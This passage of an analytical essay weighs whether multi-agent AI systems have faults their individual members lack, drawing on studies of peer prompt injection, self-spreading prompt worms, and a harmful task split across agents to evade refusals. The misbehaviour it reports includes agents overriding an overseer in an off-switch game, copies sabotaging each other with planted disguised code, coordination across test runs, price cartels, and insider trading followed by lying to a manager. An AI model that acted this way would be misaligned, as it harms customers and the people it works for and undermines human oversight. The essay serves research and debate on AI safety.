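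Paul and Nandy got a different ranking. Attacks through peer messages succeeded 31% of the time, more often than those through user requests (19%) but less often than those through documents and other tool results (43%). In the small tests of *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), injection into a group chat mostly failed. In one case an agent gave away a secret, but the two other agents did not repeat it. In a second arrangement, where a lead agent directed sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five single attempts but succeeded in three out of five trials when the testers repeated it up to 15 times. Peers don't seem to be the most dangerous source in every system, but the studies do show that an agent's resistance to attack by one route is weak evidence of its resistance by another.

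Some harmful messages contain no command. Anthropic gave an agent four scripted "scouts" that reported on things it couldn't see, such as the speed of a route, and made one of them lie at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. At the highest rate of lying, Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Authentication would not have helped, because the false reports did come from the scout they appeared to come from. Better judgement in the individual agent did help, which supports the skeptics' broader case more than it supports this premise.

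### Splitting up a harmful task

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied how the arrangement of agents changes what a malicious user can get them to do. They gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to groups of agents running the same model. In some groups a coordinator assigned work to specialists, in others the agents worked in a chain, and in others they communicated as equals. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed in each arrangement.

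| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as equals | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The likely explanation is that a specialist sees too little of the task to recognise it as harmful. One agent opens a page, another fills in a box, and each step looks harmless. In the browser tests, agents communicating as equals could all see the goal, and they completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. More communication made that system safer, but the same arrangement did worse than a single agent at coding and desktop tasks. The desktop figures are also uncertain, since 4.5% of 44 tasks is only two.

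The skeptics' four remedies would do little about this. Every message is genuine, every specialist stays within its permissions, and isolating the agents from the rest of the machine doesn't make the request less harmful. Logs would mainly help reconstruct events later. A skeptic can still blame the coordinator, which saw the full request and should have refused it. Better models did refuse. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding ones. This is fairly good evidence for answering "yes" to the alignment test, with a newer model standing in for an aligned one. Hagag and colleagues note an exception in the desktop tests, where simple delegation made even strong models more vulnerable.

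For weaker models, though, testing one agent gave little warning of how many harmful tasks a group would complete. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks alone, while a coordinator with two specialists completed 38%. Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the increase either, since the group did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks.

### Prompts that copy themselves

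A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a prompt can spread in a similar way if it includes an instruction to pass it on. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how Morris II spread such prompts through AI applications and Prompt Infection spread them through direct messages between language models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another early experiment, in which a single doctored image passed from agent to agent and broke the safeguards of more than a million of them. The attacker needed no access to the channels between the agents, because each compromised agent relayed the attack in its normal messages.

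By 2026 the targets were more realistic. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated test network. An attack counted as successful only if its prompt was written into the agent's standing instructions, ran when the agent restarted, and then spread to other agents. Of 2,250 trials, 63% met all three conditions. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five models, and the most effective route overall was a malicious add-on that one agent recommended to another.

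Zhang and colleagues then tested defences. Written warnings in the agent's instructions cut the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the prompt from doing damage, but the prompt kept spreading through agents that showed no symptoms. Isolation, a setting that OpenClaw already offered, reduced the success rate to zero, so the skeptics are right that a known remedy works. But when Zhang and colleagues examined 82 configuration files that users had published online, none had isolation switched on. Most required authentication from anyone contacting the agent, but this doesn't stop a prompt that arrives in a conversation the agent has already accepted.

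Published files may not be typical, and Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where people might notice odd requests. Results from Papadopoulos and colleagues are more reassuring. They used an AI model to breed self-spreading messages over many generations, keeping those that spread best each time. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the harmful ones on, although GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even when the researchers tried to breed messages that could overcome it. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at such messages but no evidence of a very successful one.

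The two teams used different attacks, which may explain why their results on warnings look contradictory. Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on one agent persuading another in conversation. Zhang and colleagues also used add-ons, which could place the attack prompt among the agent's own instructions and give it the same authority as the warning. A warning probably works best when the agent can still tell that the message came from outside.

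### Whether the two labels exclude each other

Researchers call the study of such attacks and defences multi-agent security. Hagag and colleagues trace it back to work from 1982 on how a network can reach agreement when some of its members are faulty or dishonest. Skeptics can fairly point out that security engineers were thinking about groups long before anyone worried about chatbots. But Hagag and colleagues add that many of the older guarantees assume messages with fixed meanings, while agents communicate in free text. Measures that make agents harder to manipulate may also make them worse at working together, a tradeoff researchers call a "multi-agent security tax".

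A problem can be both a security problem and a multi-agent problem. A self-spreading prompt is a security problem because isolating the agents stops it, and a multi-agent problem because it can't spread without a channel between agents. Some real incidents also fit both categories. The break-in at Hugging Face involved failed isolation at OpenAI and agents that shared what they learned. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case, from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5, in which copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A security team could close that route with ordinary access controls, but the team would have to compare runs to see the coordination, because a log of any single run might show only an agent reading and writing public files.

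## The claim that groups have faults their members lack

The skeptical argument assumes that a group does no serious harm if every agent in it does what it should. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) makes the fullest case against that assumption.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars swerve into each other. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This can happen in wars, and also when competing boats fish a lake until no fish are left. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

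Miscoordination will probably fade as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | A buyer turns down a good used car because the seller's word proves nothing |
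| Network effects | Small changes to agents or their links change how the whole network behaves | Errors build up as text passes from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training and the market favour some behaviours over others | Agents that developers select for beating rivals become deceptive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another in a loop | In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million |
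| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make promises they can't take back | A machine launches nuclear retaliation automatically |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Termites build a mound that no single termite could |
| Multi-agent security | Connected agents give attackers new methods and new targets | A malicious prompt copies itself from agent to agent |

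Hammond and colleagues left out risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, but kept risks that are merely much harder to handle in groups. A skeptic who thinks communication only amplifies existing faults can therefore accept many of the risks they list.

One of their own experiments illustrates this. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so a test of a single rewrite would have found a modest fault, which repetition made much worse but did not create. Because the same model did all the rewriting, a single agent revising its own draft eight times might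 have done just as badly.

Emergent agency would be the most damaging to the skeptics' argument, because a harmful goal that belongs to the group and to none of its members can't be an amplified version of a member's fault. It is also the only one of the seven factors for which Hammond and colleagues give no case study. They call their discussion of it speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no clearly dangerous example.

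### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that many safety properties of individual AI agents do not reliably carry over to groups. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, such as accepting human correction, or it may have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Similarly, bleach and ammonia are each safe enough in a cupboard but give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

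The clearest real case for this claim is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to divide the campaign into pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out. Neither the agents' training to refuse harmful requests nor Anthropic's monitoring prevented this, because each piece looked harmless. The mechanism resembles the one in Hagag and colleagues' experiments. A skeptic can again point to the agent that divided up the work, and add that the people in charge were criminals.

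The Foundation is more cautious about the Hugging Face break-in. It thinks the agents would probably not have found one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

A single example is enough to prove that a group can be unsafe even when each of its members is safe. The Foundation claims that this happens often, but supporting that claim would require a count of cases, which it does not provide.

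### Two meanings of "aligned"

Hammond and colleagues go further and argue that capable, aligned agents can produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes" even if their goals are almost the same. By "aligned" they mean loyal to the principal, which they call the thin meaning. They acknowledge that other writers use a thick meaning, which also requires what the system does to be good or beneficial. The choice between these meanings matters a great deal, as a small game shows.

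Suppose two companies, A and B, fish the same lake, and each has an agent that decides whether to fish lightly or heavily. The agents choose once, at the same time. Each cell of the table lists A's profit first and B's second.

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A fishes lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fishes heavily | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose agents A and B each fish for their own company and are loyal to it. If B fishes lightly, A's company earns 4 from heavy fishing and 3 from light fishing. If B fishes heavily, A's company earns 1 from heavy fishing and nothing from light fishing. Heavy fishing is better for A's company either way, and the same is true for B's, so both agents fish heavily and each company earns 1. Each company would have earned 3 if both agents had fished lightly, yet neither agent was disloyal or made a mistake.

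Now suppose that each agent tries to maximise the two companies' total profit. If B fishes lightly, the total is 6 if A fishes lightly and 4 if A fishes heavily. If B fishes heavily, those totals fall to 4 and 2. Light fishing is now better whatever B does, so both agents fish lightly without needing to exchange messages, and each company earns 3.

The agents don't have to care about both companies equally. Suppose each agent counts its own company's profit in full and multiplies the other company's by a weight *w*. If the other agent fishes lightly, fishing lightly is worth 3 + 3*w* and fishing heavily is worth 4. If the other agent fishes heavily, fishing lightly is worth 4*w* and fishing heavily is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, fishing lightly is worth more when *w* is greater than one third.

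Changing the rules works as well as changing the agents. A fine of more than 1 for heavy fishing would make light fishing the better choice for perfectly selfish companies. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of remedy, using monitoring, rewards and penalties to make good behaviour the better choice. They argue that collusion among agents comes from each one successfully pursuing its assigned goal, not from individual misalignment. That is true only if "aligned" has its thin meaning rather than its thick one.

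*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separately measures how well each agent's goals match its principal's and how well the goals of a whole set of players fit together ("collective alignment"). In the fishing game, each company would ideally earn 4, for a total of 8, but the most they can earn together is 6. The companies' conflicting interests cause that shortfall of 2, and no agent can remove it. The further fall from 6 to 2 comes from how the agents play.

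The game also leaves out repeated encounters, in which agents can punish overfishing and even selfish ones may learn restraint. It doesn't account for the possibility that the two agents are copies of one model, either. In that case, each might reason that the other will probably choose as it does. The realistic outcomes would then be 3 each or 1 each, so a loyal agent would fish lightly. Hammond and colleagues note that decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

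There is some evidence that language models can fail in such situations. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues gave 15 models shared resources to manage over time, including a lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Loyalty alone doesn't explain this well, because a collapse hurts every user of the resource, and even a selfish agent with some foresight would try to prevent it. Many of the failures may have come from poor planning.

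### A failure that communication prevents

In a second game, the agents have the same goal. Two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1. If they choose differently, they block each other and earn nothing.

If two robots each pick a side at random, they block each other half the time. With ten robots that must all pick the same side, the chance of success is only 1 in 512. Better goals would not help, because the robots already share a good goal. One message saying "keep left" would help, since the sender has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to disobey. The channel test therefore gives the opposite of the expected result, because removing the channel increases the harm.

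Hammond and colleagues produced a failure like this with two driving models. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in only 2. Each model had learned a good rule, but the two rules conflicted. A message could have solved the problem if there had been time to send one and if the cars had detected that they needed to coordinate.

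The two games separate the verbal part of the dispute from the factual part. People who argue about whether aligned agents would ruin the lake are arguing about what "aligned" means. The answer is yes if it means loyal to a principal and no if it means serving everyone, and both sides accept every number in the table. Whether anyone can build agents that give enough weight to outsiders, and whether companies would use them, are factual questions. A company whose agent fishes lightly beside a selfish rival earns nothing, which is close to Critch's worry about competition. How often agents with good goals will fail to coordinate, as the robots do, is also a factual question.

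Neither game gives a reason to fear communication between agents. The loyal fishing agents do damage without exchanging messages. If they could send messages, each could promise to fish lightly but would still earn more by breaking the promise. Only an enforced agreement would change their choices. So a skeptic can accept that a group of loyal agents may do harm and still hold that communication adds little to that harm.

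### Agents that accept correction

Competing interests cause the trouble on the lake, but a group can also go wrong without them. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents can each be corrigible on their own, meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off, and yet form a group that is not. This can happen even when every agent and the human overseer receive the same payoff.

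They start from an older model of a single agent, which has three options. It can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action has some value *u*, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure of *u*. The person knows it but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

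Waiting gives the person a chance to stop a harmful action, but also a chance to block a good one by mistake. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent waits exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking when the expected value is above that range, and switches itself off when the value is below it.

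Agrawal and colleagues then put two such agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate, under one overseer. They count an agent as individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is switched off. The group is corrigible only if both agents waiting is a stable outcome, meaning that neither would do better by changing its choice alone. There must also be no other stable outcome in which an agent would rather not wait.

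The proof depends on how the values of the two actions combine. If they add up, the other agent's action contributes the same amount whatever this agent does. That amount cancels out when this agent compares its options, so an agent that would wait alone will also wait when any number of other agents are present.

When the values of two agents' actions don't simply add up, each agent has to consider how much its action would add to the other's. Suppose acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, and an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4. Alone, it waits for permission, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55, so it doesn't wait. If the other agent is in the same position, it is stable for both to act without permission.

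Agrawal and colleagues give a fuller example in which two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them and earns the weighted average of what each would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The table gives the payoffs the first agent expects.

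| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

For the first agent, waiting is best only in the last column, where the second agent is not involved. Otherwise, the first agent launches its own campaign to dilute the loss it expects if the manager runs only the other one. The second agent would wait if the first did, but it expects the first to launch, so it launches too, and both override the manager. By their own estimates, they get −0.10 and 0.10, when they could have had 0.39 and 0.40 by both waiting.

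This result supports the opposing case more strongly than the fishing game does, because the agents share the manager's goals and disagree only about the facts. But each agent, when alone, prefers waiting by only 0.01, so these agents were barely corrigible to begin with. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the effect across many ways of combining the payoffs, which suggests that it isn't specific to this one, but the theorem itself proves only that such cases exist.

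The failure also depends on an overseer who makes mistakes. If an agent waits, the overseer can still choose any outcome that acting would have produced, as well as others. If the overseer always chose the best outcome, waiting could never be worse than acting, whatever the agents believed.

A skeptic can also object to the definition, since an agent that waits only when the others are switched off is not corrigible in the sense most people care about, and a group of agents that always waited would automatically be corrigible. The objection is correct, but it means that each agent has to be tested for willingness to wait while other agents act, which a test of one agent by itself would not measure.

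Communication might help here too. If the advertising agents compared their evidence and both came to expect zero profit on average from each campaign, with the same uncertainty as before, each would prefer to wait, whatever the other did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents settle on waiting, but warn that agents might also use it to mislead one another.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues contains an example where the warning matters. Two nations' AI systems detect a cyber threat. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system should act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. A promise to wait can't reliably reassure the other system, because a system that secretly planned to act would make the same promise. Its nation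 gets 4 instead of 3 if the other system believes the promise and waits.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic ran a more realistic test of conflict, inspired by behaviour it had seen in actual use. It set three copies of the same Claude model to work on a Python program and told each to convert it to a different language. The copies did not know about each other at first. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

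Every model tested turned to sabotage. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

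The models differed much more in how the fights ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised in notes or in messages attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. However, Anthropic reports that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

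There is a good argument that this was a group fault, because none of the three instructions was harmful but they could not all be carried out. An agent working alone would have had no other agent to conflict with, so an ordinary test of it could have found nothing wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation worries that more aggressive training will make agents overeager, and that small mistakes in their instructions will then cause surprising conflicts even when everyone means to cooperate.

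Poor individual judgement still explains most of what happened. An agent doesn't need to understand group dynamics to know that it should not plant disguised malicious code on a shared machine. Mythos Preview recognised the problem when it considered revoking the others' access, calling the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". Anthropic's explanation also concerns individual traits, such as whether a model considers what others are trying to do and whether it stops to ask a person when instructions are unclear. A tester could probably have exposed the fault in a single agent by adding a scripted rival that kept undoing its work.

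The alignment test, which used a newer model as a stand-in for an aligned one, had mixed results. Mythos 5 almost always ended the fight, but it did not avoid starting one. Anthropic did not report a channel test, which would have stopped the agents from messaging each other. Removing messages might well have made the fighting last longer, since the agents used them to arrange truces and would still have had the shared machine to fight over.

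In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose a language by holding a contest to see which one made the program run fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the other two agents gave up on what their users had asked for. Those two agents failed their users on the thin meaning of "aligned", but on the thick meaning they did better than agents that kept fighting. All three could still have asked a person which language to use.

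## Whether agents collude, and whether that is a new problem

Agents collude when they work together to benefit themselves or their principals at someone else's expense, as when a group of sellers keep their prices high. Collusion is tacit when the sellers do this by watching and responding to one another's prices, without any agreement or messages. Long before language models were used to set prices, economists had worked out the conditions under which collusion can last.

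### When a high price holds

In a Bertrand game, *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If every seller charges the same high price, each earns Π/*n* per round, where Π is the total profit. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny wins all the customers and earns almost all of Π. It can do this only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit afterwards.

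Let δ be the value that a seller puts today on one dollar of profit in the next round. Sticking to the high price is worth

Π/*n* + δΠ/*n* + δ²Π/*n* + … = (Π/*n*) / (1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth Π. The high price therefore holds if (Π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, because each seller's share of the profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same. Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, three need about 0.67 and eight need 0.875.

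Frequent price changes make the condition much easier to meet. Suppose each seller values a profit one year from now at 90% of the same profit today. If sellers change their prices once a year, δ is 0.9 and at most ten of them can sustain a high price. If they change prices daily, δ is about 0.9997 and more than 3,000 can.

The condition shows only that a high price can last once the sellers have reached it. Π cancels out, so the same condition applies to any price above cost, and selling at cost is stable too. The calculation therefore doesn't determine which price the sellers will pick. Messages could help them agree on one, which is the best theoretical reason to expect communication to matter here. The calculation also assumes that sellers notice an undercut at once and don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would all undercut in that round because they would have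 no future profit to protect. They would then have no reason to keep the price high in the round before, and by the same reasoning they would undercut in every round from the first.

### Prices that rise without messages

By 1999, researchers were studying programs that search for and reset prices online, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) recount in *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, the experimental companion to *Institutional AI*. Such programs were widespread on Amazon's marketplace by 2016, which implies that much of the competition there was between programs.

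In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices without communicating explicitly. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns in the long run. In 2023, however, Abada and Lambin argued that some patterns that look like collusion may arise because programs explore too little, not because of sophisticated coordination. The result also depends on the learning method, since some methods settle on the ordinary competitive outcome in some markets.

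Lin and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2024. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much of each product to make and prices fall as total output rises. Language models with a memory of earlier rounds ran the firms and divided the market by specialising in different products. The models could not message each other directly, and nobody had told them to collude.

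A language model may need far fewer rounds than a Q-learning program to learn that price wars are bad for profits, because its training data includes writing about price wars.

### Anthropic's price game

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested whether agents would collude in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete on price. Each version had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would sell what. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

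Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, and the agents still colluded. They matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board where all the sellers listed their products.

This result counts against the view that private messages cause the collusion. If the same agents collude with and without messages, then messages aren't necessary, and banning them will not protect customers. But the experiment didn't remove every channel, because the agents could still pass information through visible prices. Removing that channel would mean hiding prices from rival sellers, which is hard to do while showing them to buyers.

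The evidence is also limited because Anthropic does not say which models played, how many games it ran or how high the prices went. The price level matters because sellers with identical costs will also end up with identical prices if they compete as hard as they can. Matching prices would be good evidence of collusion at twice the wholesale price, but evidence against it at a penny above wholesale. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion and presumably saw the prices, but readers can't check how much customers lost, or whether they lost more when the agents could talk.

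Anthropic's own explanation emphasizes similarity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which can remove the differences that normally produce competition. This fits the skeptics' argument that copies can anticipate one another without communicating. But similarity doesn't always help the agents. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards.

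### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The longest record of AI cartels comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, aiming to earn as much as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there in early 2026. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The instructions gave the agents plenty of reason to be ruthless. A summary page called *Andon Labs* reports that the prompt for a later model, Mythos Preview, threatened to shut down agents that underperformed.

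*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, but did so knowingly. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules didn't forbid it, accepted the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against a rival that charged less than the agreed price, which is the punishment that the Bertrand calculation relies on. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its reasons seemed to be more about the consequences than about the act itself, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity.

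The next model, Claude Fable 5, was worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 initiated every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also used other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would still appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and its rate of emails about coordination was more than double even after adjusting for this. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a deal that could pass as "market stabilization".

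Opus 5 behaved similarly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but moved towards fixing prices anyway. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. This fits the theory, which predicts unstable cartels in a game with a fixed end.

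Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, but that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The two models Opus 5.5 played against, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either.

This is probably the skeptics' best evidence about collusion. The agents ran the same business and could still email one another and profit from colluding, but a different model did not collude. This suggests that the problem was the individual model's misalignment rather than the email channel.

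The result is weaker because Opus 5.5 faced different rivals from Opus 5, and a cartel needs at least two willing members, although thirty rejections suggest that the idea came up often enough. Comparing two finished models also can't show which change in their training made the difference. Andon Labs has suggested that models misbehave when their training environments reward it, but the Arena games don't isolate any part of training.

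Opus 5.5 is not well aligned in general either. In one single-player run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. So the change that ended the cartels was narrower than alignment as a whole. That might encourage a developer who wants to fix one fault at a time, but it also means that a customer can infer little about the rest of the agent's conduct from a clean record on cartels.

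The models may also behave better because they know they are in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player version and recalled details from the paper that describes it. The model also suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt. That was a different model in a game without rivals, and awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse, since Fable 5 sometimes excused its conduct by saying that nobody in a simulation gets hurt. Even so, an agent that refuses to join thirty cartels in a simulation may still join one in a real market.

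### Talking about collusion and doing it

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents that, unlike sellers in a market, were supposed to cooperate. The agents divided up software jobs, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings, and each team had a single measure of success. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen members of each team a private channel in addition to the public one. They did not hint at any reason to use it, and they kept the agents' instructions the same.

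They measured talk and action separately. For talk, they had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. For action, they calculated how much more each agent could have gained by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its members had less left to gain than their teammates did.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the talk score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, the true effect could easily be zero. The pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models. If gains and losses were equally likely, 11 or more gains would occur about a third of the time.

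Even the increase in talk may be fairly innocent. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of a message in which an agent tells its partner which job it is taking so that they don't both do the same one. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

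When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the pair gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models, and the talk score rose by at least one point in 15 as well. The channel had little detectable effect on the agents' actions by itself but a much larger one when combined with a bad goal, which is roughly what the amplifier claim predicts.

Some agents planned to collude but failed to follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running the Kimi K2 model gained little even when they could choose first, because they passed up the options that would have helped them. When other colluders claimed authority over their teammates or offered to trade favours, they sometimes converged on the same job and did worse than if they had not tried to persuade anyone.

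Larger models did not seem to close this gap between talk and action, since they tended to gain less from an unexplained private channel than smaller ones did. In a follow-up with five times as many random set-ups, the channel gave pairs of GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, a real advantage. Nakamura and colleagues warn that they picked this model because it had already stood out in the first round, so the result shows that such cases may exist, not that they are common.

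A simulation of insider trading produced a much larger difference between groups and single agents. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a secret tip about a coming merger. In some runs, one agent handled everything. In others, one agent gathered information, another recommended an investment, and a third made the trade and reported to a manager. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams in 68.2%.

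In 62.2% of all runs, the teams also kept lying when the manager questioned them, against 31.0% for single agents. Most of that difference arises because teams made illegal trades much more often. Among runs with an illegal trade, teams kept lying under questioning in about 91% of cases and single agents in 88%. The division of labour may explain part of the increase in illegal trading, because the agent that makes the trade receives a colleague's recommendation along with, or instead of, the raw tip. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of communication.

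Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. The teams' rate of illegal trades fell from 68% to 37%. Skeptics can cite this as evidence that improving individual agents reduces a group's misconduct. Their opponents can reply that the retrained teams still broke the rule about as often as single agents without that training.

### What a well-aligned seller would do

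The skeptics can reasonably reply that a well-aligned agent would refuse to join an explicit cartel. In a Bertrand market, one refusal may be enough to break the cartel, because an outsider can undercut it and take its customers. Refusing doesn't have to hurt an agent's business either. Fable 5, which started all the cartels in its Arena games, finished behind GPT-5.5, which never joined one. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without colluding. A market in which every seller uses the same model is more worrying, because there may be no agent that would refuse.

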